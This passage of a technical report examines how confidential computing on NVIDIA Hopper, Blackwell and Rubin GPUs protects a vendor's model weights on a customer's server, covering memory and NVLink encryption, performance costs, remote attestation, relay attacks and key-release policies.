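A bigger uncertainty is the route that carries the weights, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU programs. The relevant parts are closed source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how those parts protect the data. Two later experiments support the inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) counted calls to the CVM's encryption library and found that it decrypted 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data came back from a GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026)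 switched off the library's use of the CPU's encryption instructions, and transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. The bulk traffic is evidently encrypted, though both experiments were designed to study speed and did not search for leaks.

NVIDIA may eventually drop the staging buffer. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a CVM check a device and then give it direct access to the CVM's private memory over an encrypted link. The CPU, GPU and operating system must all support TDISP. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link and device authentication in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, still relied on staging buffers with NVIDIA's version 590 driver.

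### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

| Generation | Weights in GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Readable, behind access controls | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Readable, behind access controls | Encrypted |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | NVIDIA claims protection but doesn't specify encryption | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

Large data-centre GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Published descriptions conflict on whether the weights are encrypted there. Asad and Grunseid write that they are, but they measured speed and took the security for granted. Gu and colleagues say that the weights have to be in plaintext in HBM for the GPU to use them. Jain and colleagues also say that HBM is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, though the GPU controls who can read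 it.

Yin and Wang agree that GPU memory is unencrypted, and found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with confidential computing on. That speed is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it, since CPUs encrypt their memory with little slowdown. The evidence for unencrypted memory is good for Hopper but somewhat weaker for Blackwell, because none of these researchers directly examined the contents of a Blackwell GPU's memory.

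Plaintext in HBM is hard to intercept physically because the wires between the processor and the HBM run inside the GPU package. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very small connections, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes this attack from its threat model. Not every GPU that supports confidential computing has this physical protection. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board, so a vendor should ask NVIDIA how it protects that connection before sending valuable weights to such a card. An attacker could also use a firmware flaw to bypass the access controls on any of these GPUs without opening the package.

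NVIDIA says that its Rubin system, the generation after Blackwell, protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That could mean encryption or the same kind of access control as before. VentureBeat reported that a Rubin rack encrypts every bus, but buses carry data between components, so the data could still be unencrypted in memory.

### Protecting the links between GPUs

The example model doesn't fit on eight H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, could hold it with little room to spare. Eight B200s, with about 183 GB each, would leave more room.

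When GPUs share a model, each often holds a slice of every layer, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. The GPUs combine their intermediate results several times for each token (a word or part of a word). These results travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, usually through switch chips. The weights mostly stay on their GPUs, but the intermediate results can reveal the customer's data, and a long record of each layer's inputs and outputs might help an attacker reconstruct the weights. NVLink also lets one GPU read another's memory, so the protected area has to include NVLink.

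Protected PCIe, Hopper's solution for several GPUs, encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not over NVLink. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, say the company left NVLink unencrypted for speed. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted, but they don't distinguish between GPU generations, so the more specific account is probably right. Protected PCIe instead gives one CVM all the GPUs and treats the links between them as private. This keeps other tenants off the links in a cloud, but a customer that owns the server could try to attach instruments to them.

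Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink, and NVIDIA supports this on B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Kubernetes design list the B200 for CVMs with several GPUs, while the H100 and H200 need Protected PCIe for that. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. This encryption is a strong reason for a vendor worried about the customer's physical access to require Blackwell.

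The host still controls part of the network between the GPUs. A program called Fabric Manager sets the routes through the switches. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, it ran outside the CVM. The CVM could check the GPUs and detect whether the links were working, but it had no signed evidence of Fabric Manager's identity or of the routes. Encryption should keep a misrouted message unreadable, but the vendor has to rely on the customer's account of how it configured the switches.

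NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs in one security domain. This would help with models too large for eight GPUs. So far the only support for the claim is NVIDIA's own statement, and the system deserves the kind of outside examination that Gu and colleagues gave the H100.

### What the protection costs in speed

An early benchmark of Hopper GPUs by Jianwei Zhu and others (2024) found a performance loss of less than 7% for most queries. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the earlier benchmark identified data transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of that loss. Newer GPUs calculate faster, so the same transfer delay takes up a larger share of the total time. Using the same software on both GPUs, Yin and Wang found a loss of about 10% on an RTX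 PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own July 2026 results range from 92.5% to 99%, depending on the workload. The measurements from outside NVIDIA range much more widely:

| Measured by | GPUs | Model | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, number not given | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% |
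| NVIDIA | B300, number not given | Qwen3.5-397B | 8,192 in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 in, 2,048 out; 32 requests | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 in, 2,048 out; 32 requests | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 in, 256 out; 32 requests | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
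| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 H200, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | Not specified | 11% |

All three teams have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, while Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang at Phala, companies with a business in confidential computing. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test five times per setting, but estimated the noise in their single runs at about two percentage points. All three teams also used virtual machines for their baseline tests without confidential computing, so the figures leave out any overhead from the virtual machine itself.

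Most of the spread comes from how often the CPU and GPU have to communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that handing the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The software they tested with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made about 185 such hand-offs each time it generated the next token for its eight requests:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.8 with it, so this delay accounts for the whole difference. The delay is a smaller share of the step when the server handles more requests at once, because the step itself takes longer. Software can also use CUDA graphs to record a series of hand-offs and submit them together. In a test program that submitted a whole step this way, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%.

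The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Inference software normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending back the last tokens, but in confidential mode it has to wait for that transfer to finish. With 64 requests, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread and made a few other changes, the loss on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, nearly disappeared in most tests, though it reached 6.5% in the worst one.

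Yin and Wang recovered much of the lost speed by changing one setting. The B300 they tested produced 4,522 tokens a second without confidential computing and 3,550 with it. Turning off the software's attempts to overlap transfers raised the rate with confidential computing to 4,104. The same change would have slowed a server that wasn't using confidential computing.

Encrypting NVLink slows communication between GPUs, and software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% less bandwidth between GPUs, and small messages took about four times as long. GPUs exchange the most data while reading a prompt, so requests with long prompts and short answers slow down the most. Spreading a model over fewer GPUs helps. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much on four GPUs as on eight, and still ran at 94% of the speed. The example model needs 1 TB, which doesn't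 fit on four B200s.

A vendor that tunes its software will probably lose a few percent on long answers and perhaps 10–15% on short ones. These estimates are extrapolations, because the largest model in these tests had 397 billion parameters and the example model has a trillion.

Confidential computing slows loading the weights far more than answering prompts. Yin and Wang measured transfers to a B300 at 55.5 GB/s without confidential computing and 11.3 GB/s with it, rising to 34.2 GB/s when several processes shared the work. For a B200 in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another. If all eight GPUs loaded at once, each would receive its 125 GB of the example model in 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s, or 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Reading the disk and decrypting the file would still take longer than loading the GPUs in parallel.

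A poor loading program can matter more than any of this. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto one B300 in confidential mode. The default loader took 287 seconds, while their own loader for confidential computing took 8.4 seconds once it had set up its connections to the GPU. They didn't report a loading time without confidential computing, so these figures compare the two loaders but don't show how much the protection slows loading. At the same rates, loading the example model one GPU at a time would take about 75 minutes with the default loader and a little over two minutes with theirs.

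## Proving remotely what the machine is running

Before a vendor releases the decryption key, it has to check remotely that the key would go into a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) running approved software. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a common vocabulary for this kind of check in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. Its use cases include the vendor's situation, in which a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices, so its server checks each device before sending the model or a key.

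| RATS role | What it does | Who fills it in an on-site deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The customer's server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | An attestation service that the vendor trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The vendor, through its key broker |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip makers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The vendor for its own software, the chip makers for their firmware |

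One organisation can fill several roles, and a vendor may run the verifier itself. The customer can't run it, at least not on an ordinary server, because the customer could alter it to accept anything.

Sending evidence also puts the customer at risk, because it lists firmware versions, which would help an attacker pick a known flaw. Birkholz and colleagues therefore expect a server to make the verifier prove its identity before sending it anything sensitive.

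### From start-up to a decision

The process starts with measured boot, in which each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. On an Intel processor with TDX, the hardware measures the initial memory of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), including its virtual firmware, and stores the digest in a register called MRTD. The firmware then measures the operating system, which can measure the programs it runs. These later measurements go into run-time registers (RTMRs), which follow the same rule as the registers of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM):

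new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the digest function, and ‖ means "followed by". A malicious program therefore can't erase the measurement taken before it started.

According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), RTMR[0] covers the firmware's settings, RTMR[1] covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its boot parameters, and RTMR[2] covers the applications. AMD's SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, only a digest from the CVM's launch. A CVM on an AMD processor can record later measurements in a virtual TPM, which *Attestable Audit* places in a part of the CVM that neither its operating system nor the hypervisor can alter.

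When the server asks for the key, the verifier sends it a nonce, N, which here is an unpredictable number. The CVM generates a temporary pair of keys in its protected memory and calculates a digest of the nonce and its public key, K. The hardware adds this digest to the measurements, M, and signs the whole with its attestation key:

D = H(N ‖ K)

evidence = M, D, Sign(M ‖ D)

The CVM sends K along with the evidence so that the verifier can recalculate D. The customer controls the network and everything outside the CVM, so it could try several tricks:

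- **Replay.** The customer saves evidence from an approved start-up, changes the software, and sends the old evidence. The old D contains an old nonce, so it doesn't match.
- **Substitution.** The customer starts altered software, which changes M. If it edits M to hide the change, the signature no longer fits.
- **Interception.** The customer passes on genuine evidence but replaces K with its own public key, hoping that the vendor will encrypt the decryption key to it. D then doesn't match the new K.

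A timestamp could also show that evidence is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. A nonce shows only that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce. The measurements may date from a start-up months earlier, and the machine's state can change a moment after it signs.

The verifier needs a reason to trust the attestation key that made the signature. On Intel servers, a small protected program from Intel generates this key. Another protected Intel program certifies it with a key derived from secrets in the chip, and Intel issues a certificate for that second key. The verifier follows these signatures back to an Intel root certificate that it already holds. A software imitation of a TDX server can't produce this chain of signatures, but an attacker who extracts a real attestation key can sign false measurements.

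The verifier then compares the measurements with the reference values. The vendor can calculate its own reference values from the CVM image it ships. A policy may require an exact match, accept any of several approved kernels, or set a minimum firmware version.

It also has to check for revocation, since a chip maker may withdraw a certificate after an attack or declare old firmware unsafe after finding a flaw. The check matters particularly for GPUs. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU's certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999, so a vendor can't rely on expiry to retire a compromised GPU.

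Finally, the relying party applies its own policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, an open-source package with a verifier, a store of reference values and a key broker. By default, Trustee refuses any request that comes without valid TEE evidence. If the request passes, the broker can encrypt the decryption key with K.

### Tying the GPUs to the CPU

The example server produces nine sets of evidence, one for each of its eight GPUs and one for the CVM. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. Its lead attester, here the CVM, collects the other parts' evidence and describes how the parts fit together.

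Intel runs a verification service called Intel Trust Authority. A client program in the CVM collects the CPU's evidence, gets the GPUs' evidence from NVIDIA's driver, and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPUs' evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. NRAS returns a signed result. Intel checks that result's certificate and includes the result in its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

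Checking the CPU and GPU reports separately is not enough. A customer could run an approved CVM on one server and forward its request for GPU evidence to another, while the CVM sends the weights to a device that records them. Giving the CPU and GPUs the same nonce doesn't prevent this, because the customer can forward the nonce too.

The encrypted session between the driver and each GPU provides a better link. The CVM checks the GPU's certificate when it opens the session, and its software can insist that the same GPU signs the attestation report. The CPU's evidence includes a measurement of that software, so the vendor can tell that the version making this check is the one in use. The CVM can also add a digest of the GPU reports, G<sub>1</sub> to G<sub>8</sub>, to what the CPU signs:

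D = H(N ‖ K ‖ H(G<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ G<sub>8</sub>))

Nobody can then replace a GPU report after the CVM has collected it. A vendor choosing an attestation service should ask whether the service checks this kind of link.

Intel also offers to verify GPUs alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution. When only the GPU is verified, the client program generates the nonce, so a remote vendor cannot use it to confirm that the report is new.

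An outage at one of these services can keep a model from starting, so a customer that restarts its server during one may have to wait. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce may expire before the client finishes retrying. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee NRAS's availability for requests without an NVIDIA access key. Intel's service can use a local verifier for the GPU evidence, but the verifier still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

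The vendor also depends on NVIDIA's honesty and competence. NVIDIA makes the GPUs and runs the verifier, the store of reference values and the service that reports revoked certificates. A local verifier replaces only NVIDIA's verifier.

### A server that passes and a server that fails

Suppose the example model's vendor has approved a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. The customer starts it once as delivered and once after changing a boot parameter.

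| Check | As delivered | With a changed boot parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation status | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce and the CVM's public key | Match | Match |
| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | Matches | Matches |
| Kernel and boot parameters (RTMR[1]) | Match | Do not match |
| Eight GPU reports | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Release the key | Refuse |

For each GPU that passes, Intel's sample result shows a valid signature and nonce, secure boot on, debugging disabled, and a driver version (590.48.01) that matches a signed reference value. A single field summarises the result for all the GPUs in the request but doesn't cover any the customer left out, so the vendor's policy should also check the number of GPUs. Intel's client requires confidential mode, so a GPU with that mode off can't supply valid evidence, and the server will fail a policy that requires eight passes.

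In the failed start, the customer's administrator has added "init=/bin/sh" to the boot parameters. This makes Linux open a command line instead of starting its normal services, and the administrator hopes to copy the weights from there. The processor, firmware and kernel are genuine, and the signature is valid. But the firmware measured the new parameter before it started the kernel, so RTMR[1] has a different value and the vendor withholds the key. In NVIDIA's test set-up for Trustee, a refused client receives only the message "Access denied by policy".

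A harmless change, such as telling Linux to print fewer messages, would cause the same refusal, because a digest doesn't show how much a change matters. To find the cause, the verifier can ask for the server's log of measurements and recalculate the register from it. If the result equals the signed value, the log is accurate and shows which entry changed. If a customer installs an update to the CVM's own software, such as a new kernel, before the vendor has approved its measurements, the model will no longer start.

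### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is secure. If the approved software has a flaw, the server still passes attestation. It may pass even after someone exploits the flaw, because an attack that changes only a running program's memory doesn't change the measurements of its files.

Valid evidence doesn't show where the server is, either. Rezabek and colleagues point out that it covers the processor model, its firmware and the software, but not the processor's location. A server in the agreed building and an identical one on a laboratory bench can both produce valid evidence.

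The evidence also does not show whether anyone has opened the case, because the measurements cover software and settings and stay the same when somebody attaches a probe. Intel and AMD exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks they defend against.

### When a genuine machine answers for another

In a relay attack, one machine responds to the verifier with evidence from another. Suppose server A runs altered software. It forwards the vendor's nonce to server B, which is genuine and unaltered, and returns B's evidence as its own. If the evidence covers only the nonce, the attack succeeds. If it also covers B's public key K, the vendor encrypts the decryption key with K, and A can't decrypt it.

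Binding the evidence to K therefore keeps the weights away from A, but B may be the machine with the probe attached. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers an attacker who gets a genuine report from a server within reach and presents it with the credentials of an organisation that guards its machines well. Rezabek and colleagues describe a related "mix-and-match" attack, where the attacker runs the CVM locally and forwards queries about the host's TPM to an honest machine in a cloud data centre.

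Relays threaten the customer's data as well. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attack in which a user's program connects to an impostor, which reads the prompts and passes them to the real service. The user gets normal answers and has no reason to be suspicious. The paper's defence, TLSLatch, attests that the temporary key for the encrypted connection comes from inside the CVM, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

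*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead tests whether two protected programs are on the same machine. One encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key derived from the machine it runs on, and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the two programs derive different keys and decryption fails.

### Registering the machine

A vendor can rule out the laboratory server by accepting evidence only from chips on a list. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier can trust specific devices instead of every device a manufacturer makes, and that this often matters because people who possess a device can attack it physically.

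Sakurai has built a tool for checking that a processor is one an organisation has certified. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from data that the chip maker has certified, then signs a certificate containing that identifier. The verifier does its usual checks, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. On an Intel TDX machine, this added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for the chip maker.

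The value of such a certificate depends on who signs it. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't touch the organisation's machines, but a customer that hosts the model can touch its own, so a certificate signed by the customer would give the vendor little protection. The vendor, or an installer it trusts, would have to inspect the server, record its chips and sign the certificate. Intel's sample result includes an identifier for each GPU, so the list could cover all nine processors. The customer could then no longer pass off a second server as the registered one, but it could still move the registered one to a laboratory.

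Intel has a similar proposal for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. The signer may be the platform's owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, rather than Intel. Each statement has a start and end date, and Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years. That is a long time to rely on an old inspection, and the document, still a working draft in July 2026, recommends short lifetimes.

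Rezabek and colleagues try to prove that a CVM runs in a particular company's data centre. Their design compares the CVM's registers with measurements signed by a physical or virtual TPM that the company has certified. In the version for a whole rented server, the CVM's evidence also includes the virtual TPM's signing key, which the physical TPM releases only to the expected host software. This prevents the mix-and-match attack as long as the company doesn't tamper with its own hardware. They argue that a cloud company would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it would gain from tampering. That argument is weaker for a customer running the hardware in its own building, where tampering is less likely to become public.

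| Proposal | What it ties the evidence to | Whom the vendor has to trust about the site |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor (Sakurai) | A processor's identifier | The organisation that signs the certificate |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements (Bronk and colleagues) | An Intel platform's identifier and its owner's name | The signer and the named owner |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud providers | A cloud company registered with AMD | That company |
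| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | A TPM that the data-centre company has certified | That company |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A processor's identifier and recorded location | The alliance's members |

Of these, the Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to checking a physical site. According to Sakurai, its measures include visits witnessed by members and radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority of members must approve each addition to the register. That is expensive for a single server, but a vendor could borrow the methods. The most useful combination for an on-site deployment is probably a vendor-controlled list of chips, seals on the case and unannounced inspections. Someone could still attach a probe between inspections.

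### How the customer can check the vendor's code

Attestation alone gives the customer little assurance about the vendor's software, because the digest in the evidence doesn't show whether the program secretly keeps or forwards prompts.

If the vendor publishes the source code, the customer can inspect it, build the program and compare the digest with the one in the evidence. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often include dates or other details that change the file. *Attestable Audit* points out that a vendor can publish the server software while keeping the weights secret. That would suit many customers, since their main worry is what the software does with their data, and the vendor gives up little if the software contains no trade secrets.

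A vendor that won't publish its code can show it to an outside auditor, who inspects it, builds the program and signs a statement containing the program's digest. The customer has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and the vendor needs a new statement for every update.

*Attestable Audit* proposes replacing some of that trust with two further TEEs. One compiles the vendor's secret source code. Its signed report links a digest of the source to the measurement of the finished program, an idea that the paper takes from Hugenroth and colleagues' 2025 work on attestable builds. The other runs automated checks on the same source and signs the results. The software in both TEEs has to be open to inspection. With h for the source's digest and m for the program's measurement, the customer checks this chain:

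running program (m) → build report (m, h) → audit report (h, results)

If the values match, the running program came from the source that the tools examined. The customer never sees the source, and the vendor can't present the audit of a harmless program while running another. The reports apply to every server that runs the same program, until the chip maker revokes the firmware of the TEEs that produced them.

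How much the customer learns depends on the tools. A test that feeds a program random inputs shows only that no failure appeared during the test. A vendor could run many checks and present only the favourable results, so the customer should specify in advance which checks it wants. Libraries that the program loads later from its environment need separate measurements. A dishonest owner with physical access to the machine could forge the reports, so *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company, for the two TEEs.

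The prototype is far from a full inference server. It ran a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, on a Python script and produced a signed report. For now, a customer with very sensitive data has better reason to rely on published server code or a human audit, while restricting the CVM's outbound connections.

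## Releasing the decryption key

Once the vendor has verified a server's evidence, it has to deliver the data key, which is 32 bytes for the example model. The vendor encrypts the key so that only the confidential virtual machine (CVM) it has just checked can read it, because the key has to cross the customer's network and a host that the customer administers.

The signed evidence covers K, the public half of a temporary pair of keys that the CVM generated in its protected memory. If P is the private half and DK is the data key, the key broker calculates C and sends it, and the CVM reverses the calculation:

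C = Encrypt(K, DK)

DK = Decrypt(P, C)

The customer can record C but can't decrypt it, because P never leaves the CVM's protected memory. P also disappears when the CVM shuts down, so someone who breaks into the same server later can't decrypt an old recording.

The vendor stores DK encrypted with a key held in its hardware security module (HSM), so it has to decrypt DK before encrypting it with K. Some HSMs can do both steps internally. If the broker encrypts DK with K instead, it briefly holds DK unencrypted, and anyone who controls the broker can copy DK.

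The broker must also require fresh evidence. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), WhatsApp's servers originally sent users' devices evidence with no timestamp and no random value from the device. An attacker who had broken into one trusted execution environment (TEE) once could have saved its evidence and connection keys and reused them indefinitely. A key broker with the same flaw would keep sending data keys to anyone who had stolen P once.

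Some systems send the decryption key over an encrypted connection without wrapping it separately. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, the model owner checks that the evidence covers the public key of its TLS connection (TLS is the protocol behind HTTPS), then sends the decryption key over that connection.

### From the signed image to the first answer

In June 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for proprietary models. Its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the process into twelve steps. The design uses Kubernetes, which groups programs into pods. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own virtual machine, in this case a CVM.

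| Step | What passes between the parties | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vendor builds and signs the software image | The signed image goes to a registry, a server for downloads | Nothing yet |
| 2. The vendor encrypts the model and defines the release policy | The encrypted weights go to the customer, the policy and data key to the broker | The customer can reject a shipment with a bad signature |
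| 3. The confidential-computing software provider and the platform operator register reference values | Approved measurements go to the verifier's store | A review by the vendor, if it requires one |
| 4. The operator prepares the servers | Nothing | Unsuitable firmware or GPU settings |
| 5. Kubernetes chooses a server | A launch request moves within the customer's cluster | No server has the required features |
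| 6. Kata starts the pod in a measured CVM | The image and start-up settings enter the CVM | A bad image signature or too little memory |
| 7. The CVM requests the model key | The key's name goes to the broker | The CVM can't reach the broker |
| 8. The CVM collects evidence | A nonce goes to the CVM, and evidence comes back | A CPU or GPU can't produce valid evidence |
| 9. The broker has the evidence checked | The evidence goes to the attestation service, and a result comes back | Any mismatch with the reference values or policy |
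| 10. The broker releases the key | The encrypted data key goes to the CVM | The recipient lacks the private key |
| 11. The CVM decrypts the model | The encrypted weights enter protected memory | A wrong authentication tag or digest |
| 12. The service opens | Prompts and answers pass between users and the CVM | A gateway rejects an unapproved caller |

The vendor relies mainly on the check in step 9, because the customer runs steps 4 to 6 and can interfere with all of them. NVIDIA says the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state, among other faults.

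Red Hat, which sells a version of this system, says the hardware's evidence also covers the pod's start-up settings. So if the broker checks the measurement of those settings, an administrator who edits them to allow command-line access will not get the key.

Step 3 is risky for the vendor because the platform operator on a customer's premises is usually the customer or its contractor. If the operator can register reference values without the vendor's approval, it can register the measurement of altered software. That software would then pass step 9 with genuine evidence. A careful vendor has the verifier accept only reference values that the vendor has signed.

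Some of the other checks mostly catch honest mistakes. Red Hat warns that a confidential virtual machine downloads its software image into memory, which is only 2 GB by default, so a pod with a large image fails to start unless the operator raises the limit. Red Hat also notes on the same page that the host can see the registry password, so the vendor should assume the customer can download the image and keep secrets out of it.

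After the release, programs in the pod can fetch the key from a local address inside the CVM. The broker has checked the CVM as a whole, so the vendor has to consider every program in it that could reach that address, including any monitoring tool added for convenience.

### A sample policy

The release policy for one customer's copy of the example model might look like this:

```
KEY: example-model, version 2.1, customer 17

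RELEASE IF ALL ARE TRUE:
    image digest       is 9f3c... or b41e...
    CPU                is Intel TDX with debugging off
    CPU firmware       is at or above the approved minimum
    number of GPUs     is 8
    GPU mode           is confidential on every GPU
    chip identifiers   are on customer 17's list
    requested version  is 2.1
    broker's date      is before 31 March 2027

OTHERWISE: refuse and record the reason
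```

The policy lists two image digests because an update takes time. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) notes that a policy may allow both an older and a newer version while an operator moves from one to the other. The vendor has to remove the old digest after the update, or the customer can keep starting software with a known flaw.

Attestation evidence identifies chips and software but doesn't show who the customer is, so the policy relies on the vendor's list of registered chips for that. A password in the image wouldn't work, because anyone who can download the image could read it.

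The broker checks the expiry date against its own clock because the customer may be able to set the server's clock back. After that date, the broker stops releasing the key, but a CVM that already has the key can keep using it until the CVM restarts, unless the vendor adds a lease.

Customers will probably press hardest for exceptions to the firmware rule. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes tests in which the strict policy required up-to-date firmware, but the cloud platform reported that its firmware was out of date. The experiments used a looser firmware rule, kept the other checks, and recorded the strict policy's refusals separately. That was reasonable for a test, but a vendor that loosens the rule for a paying customer may be accepting a published security flaw.

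### Trustee and Fortanix

Trustee, the open-source package in NVIDIA's twelve steps, comes from the Confidential Containers project. It consists of the Key Broker Service, the Attestation Service and the Reference Value Provider Service. Inside the CVM, a program called the Attestation Agent collects the evidence and submits it to Trustee, and another, the Confidential Data Hub, fetches the key and passes it to the workload.

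Red Hat's version can keep keys in HashiCorp Vault, a separate system for storing secrets. Once the evidence passes, the Key Broker Service fetches the key from Vault and sends it to the CVM. Vault adds access controls and a record of who used each key. However, the readable key still passes through the broker, so storing it in Vault doesn't protect it from someone who controls the broker.

Red Hat also supplies two ready-made configurations. The permissive one is for development and allows all requests, so a vendor has to keep it out of production.

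Fortanix, a security company, sells a commercial alternative. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a design that uses two Fortanix products. Confidential Computing Manager checks the CPU and GPU evidence and issues a certificate to the CVM. Data Security Manager stores or wraps the model keys and releases them under the approved policy. A vendor considering this design should ask whether the certificate alone is enough to get a key from Data Security Manager. If it is, whoever controls the authority that issues certificates can give an unchecked machine access to the keys.

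Fortanix says that it encrypts models with a "non-exportable key" in an HSM and that it releases encryption keys to the verified TEE. These can't be the same key, because a non-exportable key never leaves the HSM. The company probably means that the HSM keeps a wrapping key and the CVM receives a data key. A buyer should ask Fortanix to confirm this in writing and to state whether the data key is ever readable outside the HSM and the CVM.

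NVIDIA reports testing the Fortanix design on Dell servers with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Each server has about 760 GiB of GPU memory, too little for the 1 TB example model. NVIDIA also lists eight-GPU platforms with more memory as supported, but a listing is weaker evidence than a test on the machine the vendor intends to use. NVIDIA says other key managers could replace Fortanix if they support attestation.

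### Where to keep the key

NVIDIA leaves key release to a "key-management authority" that implements the vendor's policy. Several organisations could fill that role, and the choice determines who can release the key without anyone else's agreement and who can stop the model from starting. The customer can always switch off its own server, so the table leaves that out.

| Where the key is | Who can release it alone | Who can block its release |
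|---|---|---|
| The vendor's HSM in a cloud | The vendor | The vendor or the cloud company |
| An HSM on the customer's site | Whoever controls the HSM's policy and the broker that instructs it | The customer, and the vendor if it can still send the HSM commands |
| A third party's HSM | The third party | The third party |
| A hardware token or dongle | Whoever has the token and its PIN | Whoever has the token |
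| Two shares, both required | Nobody | Either holder |
| Three shares, any two required | Nobody | Any two holders together |

A cloud HSM suits the vendor best because the vendor's staff control the key-release policy and the customer can't access the device. However, the customer then depends on the vendor, the cloud company and the network connection between them, at least whenever the model restarts.

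An HSM on the customer's site removes the need for an outside connection. Fortanix offers its key manager on-site or as an online service. Fortanix's HSM meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US standard that requires protection against physical tampering, so opening the HSM may well be harder than attacking the GPU server that receives the key.

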